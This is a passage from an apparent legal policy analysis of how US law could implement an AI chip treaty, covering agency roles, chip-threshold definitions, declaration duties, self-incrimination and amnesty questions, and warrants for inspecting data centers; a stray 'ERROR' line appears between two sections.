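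Congress may be unable to put the program under an independent commission whose members the President could not fire over policy, though owners and other governments might trust such a body more. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot give members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 precedent on which independent commissions had relied.

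The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* treated writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A chip commission would need at least some of these powers. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new chip regulator would lack.

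If Congress protected a chip commission's members from removal anyway, owners would have another ground for suing, but it would probably not stop the program. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an invalid limit on removal does not automatically void what an official has done. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present or a supermajority vote. Those rules would restrain a President somewhat, but a commission with too many vacancies to meet the minimum could not issue orders. A single department head whom the President can fire would be safer in court and could act faster.

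*Slaughter* also left open whether Congress can protect judges of the Court of Federal Claims from removal. That court would hear most large compensation claims from chip owners, who would have less reason to trust a promise of fair payment if the President could fire its judges at will.

### A workable division

Congress could avoid another dispute between agencies over authority by stating in the statute which agency does each job. The Secretary of Commerce, whose office already exists and requires Senate confirmation, would sign all orders to chip owners.

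| Job | Agency | Rule to put in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison with the treaty body | State | State is the National Authority but cannot give orders to owners |
| Rulemaking | Commerce | State has 10 days to object to a draft rule |
| Register | Commerce | State, Energy and the FBI have direct access |
| Escorting inspectors | Commerce and the FBI | Environmental and safety officials stay away |
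| Physical custody | Energy, through the NNSA | Energy is responsible for chips once it signs for them |
| Destruction | Energy, through the NNSA | Energy acts only on a written order from Commerce |
| Payment | Treasury | The money comes from a separate fund |
| Prosecution | Justice | Other agencies refer suspected crimes to the FBI |

Treasury is a sensible choice to pay chip owners because it already pays most court judgments against the federal government. Commerce would also be less tempted to offer owners too little if the money didn't come from its own budget.

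Commerce is the weakest point. Energy cannot collect chips that are missing from the register, and Treasury cannot pay for them, so a delay at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would hold up everyone else. In November 2026, CBS News reported in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) that former officials alleged "chaos" at the department and a failure to act on evidence of smuggling. The same month, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) described a department that was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. That approach would be a problem for an agency that needs thousands of owners to file accurate reports within weeks. Congress could have Energy and the FBI lend staff to BIS, but those staff would need training on the register well before the treaty took effect.

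## Defining covered chips and keeping the definition current

An owner has duties under a chip statute only if its hardware meets the definition of a covered chip cluster. The definition must be exact enough for owners to apply to their own machines, because a mistake could lead to a fine or a prison term. It must also keep up with the treaty, since the threshold can change in a single day under the draft agreement.

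### Counting chips

The draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents has a gap. Article II measures a chip either by its speed at 16-bit arithmetic or by its total processing performance. The second measure, a formula from US export controls, multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840.

The two measures agree for the H100 but not for every chip. Suppose a newer chip matches the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic and can also perform 6,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Its score is 6,000 × 4, or 24,000, which is about 1.5 H100-equivalents. A company with 11 of these chips has 11 H100-equivalents by the first measure and almost 17 by the second. Export controls use a chip's highest score, and a chip statute should specify the same rule.

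It is less clear which chips count at all. Article II covers chips designed mainly for AI and may also cover other hardware that works well for AI, but it leaves the details to an annex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A powerful gaming graphics card might qualify. Congress could require Commerce to publish a list of chip models and their H100-equivalent ratings, so that owners only have to add up the ratings. The statute could also protect owners who relied on the list in good faith.

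### When an owner of 12 chips becomes liable

Article III of the draft agreement lets the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body, change the size threshold for a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the council's two initial members, the United States and China, can veto it. Scher and colleagues write that the threshold might need to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8.

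Suppose the Director-General makes that cut on March 1. Under the treaty, a company with 12 H100s in one room, worth about $370,000 at the 2025 price, would then hold a covered cluster, as would every owner of exactly two standard eight-chip servers. None of these clusters was covered the day before. When their owners become liable under American law depends on how Congress wrote the definition.

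If Congress wrote the number 16 into the statute, an owner of 12 chips would have no duties until Congress amended the statute. If the treaty later covered that owner, the United States would be in breach until the amendment passed. A fixed definition gives owners clear notice, but Congress would be unlikely to pass an amendment within 30 days.

Congress could instead use dynamic incorporation, defining a covered cluster as whatever the treaty covers "as modified from time to time", so that the statutory definition changes automatically with the treaty. The owner of 12 chips would then become liable on March 1, perhaps before any American official had announced the cut in the threshold.

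The remaining option is for Congress to authorize an agency to change the number. The owner then becomes liable when the agency's rule takes effect, which may never happen if the statute permits the agency to adopt treaty changes but does not require it to.

| Technique | When the owner of 12 must comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | When Congress amends the statute | The United States is in breach until then |
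| Dynamic incorporation | March 1 | Constitutional challenges, and owners who have not heard about the cut |
| Agency must adopt, by the usual procedure | About a year later | The emergency change expires long before the rule is ready |
| Agency must adopt, by a fast procedure | Days after March 1 | Lawsuits over the skipped steps, unless the statute clearly allows them |
| Agency may adopt | When the agency chooses, if ever | Nothing forces the agency to act |

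A duty to adopt changes by a fast procedure is the best choice for a treaty with 30-day emergency powers. The older treaties show the problems with the other options.

### How the 1998 Act follows the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. The criminal title of the 1998 Act refers to chemicals "listed in schedules contained in the Annex on Chemicals" without giving a date, so a court could read the reference as including later changes to the annex. Section 3 of the Act instead lists the scheduled chemicals by name, as they stood in 1998.

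The criminal ban hardly depends on the schedules. The Act defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people through its action on the body, so a newly invented nerve agent was illegal as a weapon even before it was listed in any schedule. A chip statute cannot rely on such a general definition, because a covered cluster may differ from a lawful one only in crossing a numerical threshold.

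Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on its schedules of chemicals. In October 2018, seven months after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding agents of this kind to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that members approved the addition in November 2019. The change bound every member on June 7, 2020, 180 days after formal notice, according to the OPCW (2020). The US Commerce Department did not add the agents to its regulations until January 7, 2021, seven months after the change became binding.

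That delay probably did little harm, because hardly any company has a commercial reason to make a nerve agent. But the convention had given governments 180 days to prepare, while the draft agreement's emergency power gives them no time to prepare.

A limit that Congress wrote into the 1998 Act caused a much longer delay. The Act forbids routine reporting requirements for mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical. In 2009 the convention's members adopted stricter guidelines for the three most toxic chemicals on that schedule. Under these guidelines, companies must declare some mixtures with concentrations just above 1 percent if the yearly quantities are large enough. Commerce kept its threshold at 30 percent until July 2023, when it lowered the threshold to 10 percent, the lowest level the Act allowed, according to the Federal Register.

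More than 13 of those years passed because nothing compelled Commerce to act. The part of the gap below 10 percent remains because only Congress can close it. If Congress sets a minimum threshold for chips, it should therefore choose a number well below any threshold the treaty body is likely to adopt.

### The ozone treaty and *NRDC v. EPA*

The Clean Air Act is the best-tested American statute for following a changing treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members can tighten the limits through "adjustments" that need no new ratification. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a faster phaseout schedule, after notice and comment, whenever the Protocol changes to require one. Another section of the Code provides that the stricter provision governs if the statute and the Protocol conflict.

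This duty worked, but slowly. In November 1992 the Protocol's members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1994 to 25 percent of its earlier level and to end it by 1996. EPA proposed a rule in March 1993 and issued the final version on December 10, with most of it taking effect on January 1, 1994 (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 1993). The final rule came 13 months after the agreement, and an emergency cut in the chip threshold would have expired a year before that.

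Some of the time was useful. EPA first proposed a limit of 15 percent for 1995, stricter than the treaty required. It then decided that this could hurt makers of medical inhalers and people with older air conditioners, so it asked for comments on 25 percent and adopted that figure. A chip agency that skips comments will miss some such mistakes, so it should at least collect comments afterward.

Congress did not always want the law to follow later changes to the treaty. In 1998 it ordered EPA to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998", the date of the spending law that also contained the 1998 Act.

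The main court ruling on automatic adoption of treaty decisions, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), concerned methyl bromide. The Protocol allowed exemptions for "critical uses" after 2004, in amounts its members set at their meetings. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which 7,659 could be new production. They also agreed that countries should take existing stocks into account. EPA permitted the full amount of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole year's allowance.

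The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that EPA had violated the members' decisions and therefore the law. The court held that these later decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits this by treating the decisions as political commitments.

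The judges gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France. If the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed. A week later, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted that legal bloggers had focused mostly on the suggestion that making such decisions law would be unconstitutional.

The holding is narrower. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not "adjustments", which Congress had expressly included in its definition of the Protocol. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty and did not interpret its words.

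A change under Article III of the draft agreement looks more like an adjustment, because the article specifies which number can change and which official can change it, and the new number replaces the old one in a definition. If Congress expressly adopted such changes in advance, *NRDC v. EPA* would not settle a challenge to them. A court would have to decide the constitutional question the D.C. Circuit avoided, and owners would have a good reason to keep litigating.

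### Who may change a criminal law

That question falls under the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand its lawmaking power to others. The Supreme Court has long required only that Congress give the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, even though Congress had set no dollar limit on what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could collect from phone companies. The majority held that it was enough for Congress to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power.

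The ruling helps a statute that delegates the threshold to Commerce. Congress could state the policy (to carry out the treaty and prevent unmonitored training) and specify the lowest threshold Commerce may set. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added in a concurrence that the doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. The Court also rejected an objection to the private company that helps run the fund, because the company answers to the FCC, which makes the decisions.

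Dynamic incorporation is harder to defend on this reasoning. The Director-General does not answer to any American agency, and the new threshold would bind owners for 30 days without American approval before the United States could use its veto. Another version of the treaty, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such veto. Under its Article III, a council of 15 members decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. If only the minimum of 10 members were present, six votes could extend the change even if the United States voted against it.

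The owner of 12 chips could also object that it lacked fair notice. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give people a reasonable chance to know what it forbids. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the police as a felon in Los Angeles. She had done nothing except live in the city, and nothing suggested that she knew of the duty. A company that has not moved its 12 chips since last week would be in much the same position if prosecutors charged it with failing to declare them.

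ERROR

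## Declaration duties and amnesties for late declaration

Owners of covered chips may be hard to find unless they report them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to come under a treaty's control through declarations. Satellites can usually identify a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive features. A lab with 24 chips in a back room is practically undetectable until it declares them.

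### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten drew on data from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates chip sales and ownership. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to an owning company. Another 1.1 million belonged to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in groups of 24, there would be more than 41,000 groups to find.

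The largest holdings are much easier to cover. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a few declarations would account for most of the American total.

These figures can't serve as a count of what American owners must declare, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* works mainly from sellers' revenue, does not record which country the chips are in, and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese estimate. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates that the capacity OpenAI uses more than quadrupled during 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

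### Who has to file

The 1998 Act requires reports from anyone in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a covered chemical, or who proposes to do so. That works for a chemical plant, where one company usually does most of these things, but a single AI server may involve an owner, a tenant, a landlord, a customer and a bank.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. Outside investors may own part of a data center through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one asset, and a lender may hold the chips as collateral. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally in such cases, which is fine for research but too informal for a statute with penalties.

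The main duty to declare should fall on whoever can open the rack and read the serial numbers, with smaller duties for the legal owner and anyone else with an interest in the server. If only the legal owner had to declare, the duty might fall on a special-purpose vehicle with no employees. Requiring a declaration from everyone with an interest would give the government several reports on the same server, including one from a cloud customer that has no physical access to it.

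| Person | What it knows | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in possession | Models, serial numbers, location | Files the full declaration |
| Lessee in possession | The same, for leased chips | Files the full declaration and names the owner |
| Owner that has leased out its chips | Who has them | Names the lessee and lists the chips |
| Data-center operator | Tenants, power supply, links between tenants | Lists tenants that may hold AI chips |
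| Cloud customer | What it runs, but often not on which chips | None, unless it controls the hardware |
| Lender | The collateral listed in the loan | Supplies the list on request |

The operator's list would show which unrelated tenants have chips that together form a covered cluster. Commerce could then notify them, and penalties could start only after the notice.

Sellers should report their sales too. Commerce could then check declarations against sales lists from Nvidia, the server builders and the distributors, although these lists would often trace chips only as far as a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a trade with only a few major distributors but many small resellers.

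The government's export records cannot replace declarations. They show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today. The general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs either, although Commerce requires them from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centers with advance approval to receive controlled chips. These operators must also report twice a year, so Avellar and Grunewald treat their obligations as a model for wider inventory rules. A chip statute could start from the same forms but would need updates at least every 90 days.

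### What the declaration should contain

Title IV of the 1998 Act requires companies to keep records, let officials see them and file reports. It limits the reports to the "minimum amount of information and data necessary" for the OPCW to do its job. This limit protects companies, since each extra question could expose a trade secret.

A chip statute that copied the rule word for word would leave out who owns the chips, who has a loan secured on them and whom to call about moving them. Commerce would need these facts as well as the details for the treaty's register. An owner could object that the treaty body had no use for the lender's name. Congress could avoid this argument by authorizing a two-part form, with one part for the treaty register and one that stays with American agencies. The minimum-information rule could then limit each part to what its purpose requires.

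The form should ask for chip models as well as totals, so that Commerce can check the owner's arithmetic against its list of ratings. Serial numbers also need checking. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put copied labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to fool inspectors.

Title IV keeps trivial holdings out of the system by exempting mixtures with less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical and certain by-products that go straight into a waste stream, in addition to setting the 10 percent floor for Schedule 2 mixtures. The size threshold serves the same purpose for chips. A waste exemption for chips would conflict with Article V's rule on broken and retired chips. Owners of 8 to 16 H100-equivalents could file a one-page notice with contact details, so that Commerce could warn them if the threshold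 fell.

Title IV also protects what companies report. The public cannot obtain confidential business information through the Freedom of Information Act. An official who willfully discloses it without authority faces up to five years in prison, and the same rules apply to OPCW employees. But the OPCW, other member governments and congressional committees can receive the information under certain conditions. The government may also publish it when that serves the national interest, usually after giving the company 30 days' notice and, if it objects, a hearing.

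Chip owners would want similar protection, because a register of locations and connections would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies as well as competitors. Drafters would need to take more care with an exception in Title IV that requires the government to share confidential information with other federal agencies to enforce the 1998 Act "or any other law". If a chip declaration reveals a crime, that exception could make the duty to declare unenforceable against the person who filed the declaration.

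### When declaring means confessing

The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". The leading warning for drafters of a register is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act of 1934 required people who possessed certain weapons, including machine guns and short-barreled shotguns, to register them with the Treasury. Prosecutors charged Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm. He argued that registering would have forced him to incriminate himself, and the Court agreed, in five steps:

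1. The law compelled an answer. A possessor had to give a name, an address, the weapon's location and any felony record, or face prosecution.
2. The answer pointed to a crime. People who had obtained a weapon lawfully generally did not need to register again, so the duty fell mainly on those who had broken the Act's rules on making or transferring weapons.
3. The danger was real, because registration would substantially increase the chance of prosecution.
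4. The exception for ordinary regulatory records did not apply. The government can often require businesses to keep and produce records, but these questions targeted a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities".
5. Possessing an unregistered firearm and failing to register it were in substance the same offense. Prosecutors could not get around the privilege by charging possession.

The Court held that a proper claim of the privilege was a full defense. It left the registration rule in place because some people, such as someone who had found a lost gun, might have nothing to confess. The government asked the Court to save the prosecutions by restricting how officials could use the information, but the Court declined.

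Most chip owners would have a weak argument under *Haynes* if they declared on time. Owning 24 H100s is legal, and a declaration duty for all covered clusters would apply mostly to ordinary businesses, so the second and fourth steps would fail. But those steps would hold for someone holding chips that were stolen or bought for smuggling. They could also hold for an individual who missed the deadline, because declaring late means admitting to the offense of not declaring on time.

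Congress responded to *Haynes* nine months later with *Public Law 90-618* (1968), the Gun Control Act. It barred the use of registration information, "directly or indirectly", as evidence against the person who supplied it in a criminal case about a violation committed before or at the time of registration. Prosecutors could still use the information to prove that the registration itself was false. The law also gave people 30 days to register weapons they already had.

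The word "indirectly" matters because it bars officials from using a declaration as a lead to other evidence. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a weaker protection for members of the Communist Party because it still allowed officials to use a registration this way. A chip statute would have the same defect if it kept a declaration out of court but let investigators use it to find the declarant's bank records.

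In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amended firearms law in a case about hand grenades. It relied on the law's limit on using the information and on a new requirement that the person transferring a weapon register it to the recipient. In practice, the Treasury also did not share the records with other law enforcement agencies. The protection did not cover crimes the owner might commit later. The Court left open whether the Constitution required full immunity from prosecution, but in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) it held that a ban on direct and indirect use was enough.

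Individual declarations that reveal a possible crime should therefore go into a separate file that criminal investigators cannot open. The FBI could have direct access to the rest of the register. If prosecutors later charged the declarant, they would have to prove that their evidence came from an independent source, and a separate file would make this easier to prove.

### Why a company cannot refuse

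Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), reasoning that the state gives a corporation its powers and may examine how it uses them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that even the president and sole shareholder of a small company had to hand over its records when they might incriminate him personally. The prosecution could use the records but could not tell the jury that he had produced them.

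The 1968 firearms law takes the same approach, since its limit on using information protects only a "natural person". A chip statute could likewise force a cloud company to declare smuggled chips and let the government use the declaration against it.

The person who prepares a company's declaration, unlike the company itself, may be able to claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court held that a union official could refuse to testify about the whereabouts of records he had not produced, because his own words might incriminate him. If a company's head of hardware bought the smuggled chips, the company should appoint someone else to complete the form. A sole proprietorship is harder to deal with, because its owner may claim the privilege as an individual. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, but they may include the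 smugglers the government most wants to find.

### What earlier amnesties achieved

An amnesty lets people correct a violation without punishment. The 1968 US firearms amnesty let owners keep the weapons they registered. Australia, New Zealand and Canada combined amnesties with buybacks of newly banned weapons. Owners have much less to lose from declaring if they can keep what they declare. A large data center that could stay in place under monitoring would be closer to the 1968 model, and a lab that had to send its servers away would be closer to a buyback.

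| Program | Time allowed | Payment | Recorded response | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1968 | 30 days | None, but owners kept the weapons | About 65,000 registered | How many stayed unregistered |
| Australia, 1996–97 | 12 months | Yes | About 640,000 surrendered | How many banned weapons existed |
| New Zealand, 2019 | About 6 months | Yes | About 60,000 surrendered or modified | Estimates of the total ran from 55,000 to 240,000 |
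| Canada, since 2020 | More than 6 years so far | Yes, but the program is ending | 41 percent surrendered | How officials estimated the total |

The American figure comes from Larson, a researcher who wrote about the firearms registry in the enthusiast magazine *Small Arms Review* in 2000. By 1998 the registry listed only 57,238 of these weapons, partly because officials had since removed some collectors' items from the law's coverage. Larson also reported an estimate that more than 100,000 registered weapons of all kinds belonged to people who had died. Records can become unreliable even when owners comply, so a chip owner should receive a receipt that counts as proof of filing if the government loses its copy.

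New Zealand's compliance rate depends heavily on how many banned weapons there were. If there were 240,000, owners dealt with only a quarter of them. Another estimate, 55,000, was too low, because owners dealt with more weapons than that. Before the ban, New Zealand had not registered most of the weapons, and several Australian states had not registered rifles and shotguns. The Canadian figure, from Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026), has a similar weakness, since a precise percentage can rest on a rough guess about how many weapons owners had.

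Chip manufacturers know fairly accurately how many chips they made. The government could compare declared serial numbers with sales records to see which batches had not been declared. It still could not tell immediately whether a missing chip was in a closet, in another country or in a landfill.

Voluntary disclosure to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the closest existing program to an amnesty for chips. A company that reports its own export violation can expect a smaller penalty but not immunity, and BIS can refer the case to prosecutors. Export rules also restrict anyone from moving or using items they know were exported illegally, unless BIS gives permission. A chip statute should grant that permission automatically to owners delivering smuggled chips to a monitored facility.

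### The incentive to wait

A government can keep extending an amnesty that has no firm end, as Canada has done for owners of banned firearms. It banned more than 1,500 models in May 2020 and later raised the total to over 2,500. Bronskill (2026) reported in *CP NewsAlert* that owners had until October 30, 2026, to dispose of or deactivate their weapons. But the Supreme Court of Canada had agreed in March to hear a challenge to the first bans, and in June the government extended the amnesty again. According to the Yukon Government (2026), it will now run until 90 days after the court's ruling, which is not expected before mid-2027.

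On the day of the old deadline, Wilson (2026), in *REMINDER*, told members of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights that they could let the date "come and go without worry". Owners who surrendered a rifle early could not expect to get it back if the challenge succeeded. Waiting let them keep the rifle until the challenge was decided, with no risk of prosecution in the meantime if they followed the amnesty's conditions.

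Canadian gun owners who wait may lose compensation, because the payments could end before the amnesty does. Dhaliwal (2026) reports in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* that the public safety minister confirmed in late October that the buyback was nearing its end. The coalition's president warned that owners might later have to give up their weapons without compensation. That threat could persuade some owners to act sooner, but it could also give them a stronger grievance to take to court.

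Delaying declaration can be profitable as well as safe for chip owners. Suppose each of a lab's 24 chips earns $2 an hour and would sit idle after declaration. Keeping them secret for 90 days would bring in about $104,000. The maximum civil penalty for a reporting violation under the 1998 Act is $5,000, so a chip statute would need much larger penalties.

A short first deadline is realistic because filing a list takes much less time than moving servers. Congress could require declarations within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and allow another 30 days for late ones. Owners would then have 46 days until day 106, the deadline for giving notice of the last transfers. A hospital or university that does not know what its departments have bought may need more than 30 days, so it could file an incomplete list on time and correct it during the second month. Congress does not need a treaty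 to ask companies what they own, so the statute could also start the first period before the treaty takes effect.

Commerce should have no power to extend the deadline for everyone because of a lawsuit. A court might excuse the owner who sued, but other owners would still have to file. This rule is easier to defend for declarations than for surrender, since an owner who declares keeps the chips while judges decide whether the government may take them. Owners would still worry, with some reason, that the government would use the register to find and seize their chips.

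The 1968 law let the Treasury announce any number of later amnesties, each lasting up to 90 days. None had followed by 2000, but some owners were still hoping for one. Closing the register completely also has drawbacks. According to ATF's *National Firearms Act*, the federal firearms bureau's official summary, someone who already has an unregistered weapon now has no way to register it. A chip statute with the same rule would give the owner of a forgotten server a strong reason not to report it.

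Congress could let owners declare their chips at any time, but on worse terms the longer they wait. Owners who declared in the first 30 days could receive a bonus on top of whatever compensation the Constitution requires. Those who declared from day 31 to day 60 would get no bonus but would face no penalties for lateness. After day 60, an individual who surrendered chips would still be protected from having the declaration used against them in a criminal case, but could lose the chips through forfeiture.

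Individuals holding smuggled chips could claim the privilege against self-incrimination and stay silent unless the statute barred the use of their declarations against them. Congress would not have to offer companies anything, but a company that expects prosecution may destroy its records or send the chips abroad. Full immunity would bring in more hardware, but deliberate smugglers would go free and might be paid for their chips. A narrower offer would protect companies only against the use of their own declarations, and only for violations before the statute was introduced in Congress. Prosecutors could still bring cases they had built independently, and nobody could count on a pardon for smuggling chips while Congress debated the bill.

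## Inspection warrants for data centers

The government can rely on owners' declarations only if it can check them, so a chip statute must let American officials and treaty inspectors into data centers. The Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes, forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. The statute therefore has to specify what officials must show a judge when an owner refuses to let them in.

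### Two kinds of warrant

Police normally need a criminal warrant to search a building for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must show probable cause to believe that the evidence is there. A routine inspector cannot show probable cause, because nothing yet suggests that the owner has done anything wrong.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that San Francisco could not punish a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors into his rooms without a warrant. But it also held that inspectors could get a warrant without any evidence about his rooms if they followed reasonable standards for the whole area, such as the time since the last inspection. This is called an administrative warrant. *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, required a warrant procedure for business premises too.

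In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the warrant requirement to federal workplace inspections. Bill Barlow, who ran a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, had turned away a safety inspector after learning that his company had simply come up in the agency's selection process. The government argued that employers would hide hazards while it sought a warrant. The Court answered that inspectors could get a warrant ex parte (with the judge hearing only the government's side) and return without further notice. A general inspection plan based on neutral criteria would be enough for a warrant.

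A neutral plan for inspecting chip sites might pick 5 percent of declared sites at random each month and add any site that has gone a year without a visit. Inspectors could then visit a lab that had declared 24 H100s even if nobody suspected it of anything. A criminal warrant for the same lab would need facts, such as a dealer's records showing that it had bought 48. If an inspection turns up signs of a crime, officials need a criminal warrant to keep searching for evidence to use at trial, as the Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), an arson case.

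### Could inspectors do without a warrant?

Inspectors need no warrant for some closely regulated businesses. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had entered a Brooklyn junkyard, copied identification numbers from cars and parts, and found through a police computer that some were stolen. Chip inspectors would check serial numbers against the register in much the same way. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that owners in such industries can expect less privacy. It set three conditions:

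1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect regular inspections and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down this rule 5–4 because operators could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court said it had recognized only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, since they are not inherently dangerous and most of the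 rules they follow apply to many other businesses. Little wrote in *Opinion analysis* that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine.

The government would have a serious argument that data centers belong on the list of closely regulated industries. A treaty to prevent a catastrophe would show a substantial government interest, and chips, like the stolen car parts in *Burger*, can disappear quickly. A new industry can also qualify. *Burger* quotes an earlier warning that a test based only on age would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power.

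But this argument would be weakest in the treaty's first months. The Court has reasoned that people who enter a closely regulated trade accept its inspections, but a university that bought 24 chips before the treaty had not agreed to any. Fire codes and generator permits resemble the general rules that did not make hotels a closely regulated industry in *Patel*. The government would also struggle to show that it could not use ex parte warrants, which would still let inspectors arrive unannounced.

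The exception is more likely to cover a facility that applies for a license to hold other owners' chips after the treaty starts. Its operator would know the inspection rules in advance. Congress could set how often inspectors visit, as it did for mines. The Court upheld that scheme, which required at least four inspections a year at some sites. A license would also suit permanent monitoring better than a warrant, which covers a single, time-limited visit. But if Congress copied the 1998 Act's ban on making people waive constitutional rights in return for a benefit, an owner could argue that the license was such a benefit.

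For everyone else, requiring warrants would probably reduce litigation. Under *Patel*, owners can challenge a search law as a whole, without relying on the facts of a particular inspection, and Barlow won an injunction against the clause that allowed inspections without a warrant. One early ruling could therefore stop warrantless chip inspections across the country, while a dispute over one warrant would normally affect only one building.

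### Section 305, step by step

Section 305 of the 1998 Act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, largely follows *Barlow's*. Before a routine inspection, the State Department must send written notice to the owner and the person in charge of the site, within six hours of hearing from the OPCW if possible. The notice names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the site. The government must then ask for consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason.

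Some sites also have a facility agreement between the United States and the OPCW, which lists the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. The U.S. Congress let owners help prepare these agreements and provided in section 302 that no agreement may limit an owner's right to refuse consent.

The Act does not require the government to report how often owners refuse inspections, although its annual report to Congress must cover the number and cost of inspections, the inspectors whom the United States barred, and companies' claims of lost trade secrets. In *Barlow's*, the Court expected the great majority of businesses to consent and noted that the government had shown no widespread pattern of refusal. Chip owners might refuse more often, because an inspection could be the first step toward losing their hardware. A chip statute should require a yearly count of refusals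 and of the hours it took to get each warrant.

If the owner refuses, the government can apply for a warrant from a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks otherwise. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue the warrant promptly if an official's sworn affidavit covers eight points. One is that the OPCW followed the convention's procedures in choosing the site. The OPCW uses a computer to pick plants with Schedule 3 chemicals at random, weighting the selection by geography and by what it knows about each site. A judge could easily recognize this as a neutral plan.

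The affidavit must also show that the inspection fits within two caps. The first is meant to limit most kinds of plant site to one routine inspection a year, but it is loosely worded. The official must state that the site "has not been subject to more than 1" that year, which would still be true after the first visit. The second limits the whole country to 20 routine inspections a year of facilities related to Schedule 3 chemicals or to certain unlisted organic chemicals.

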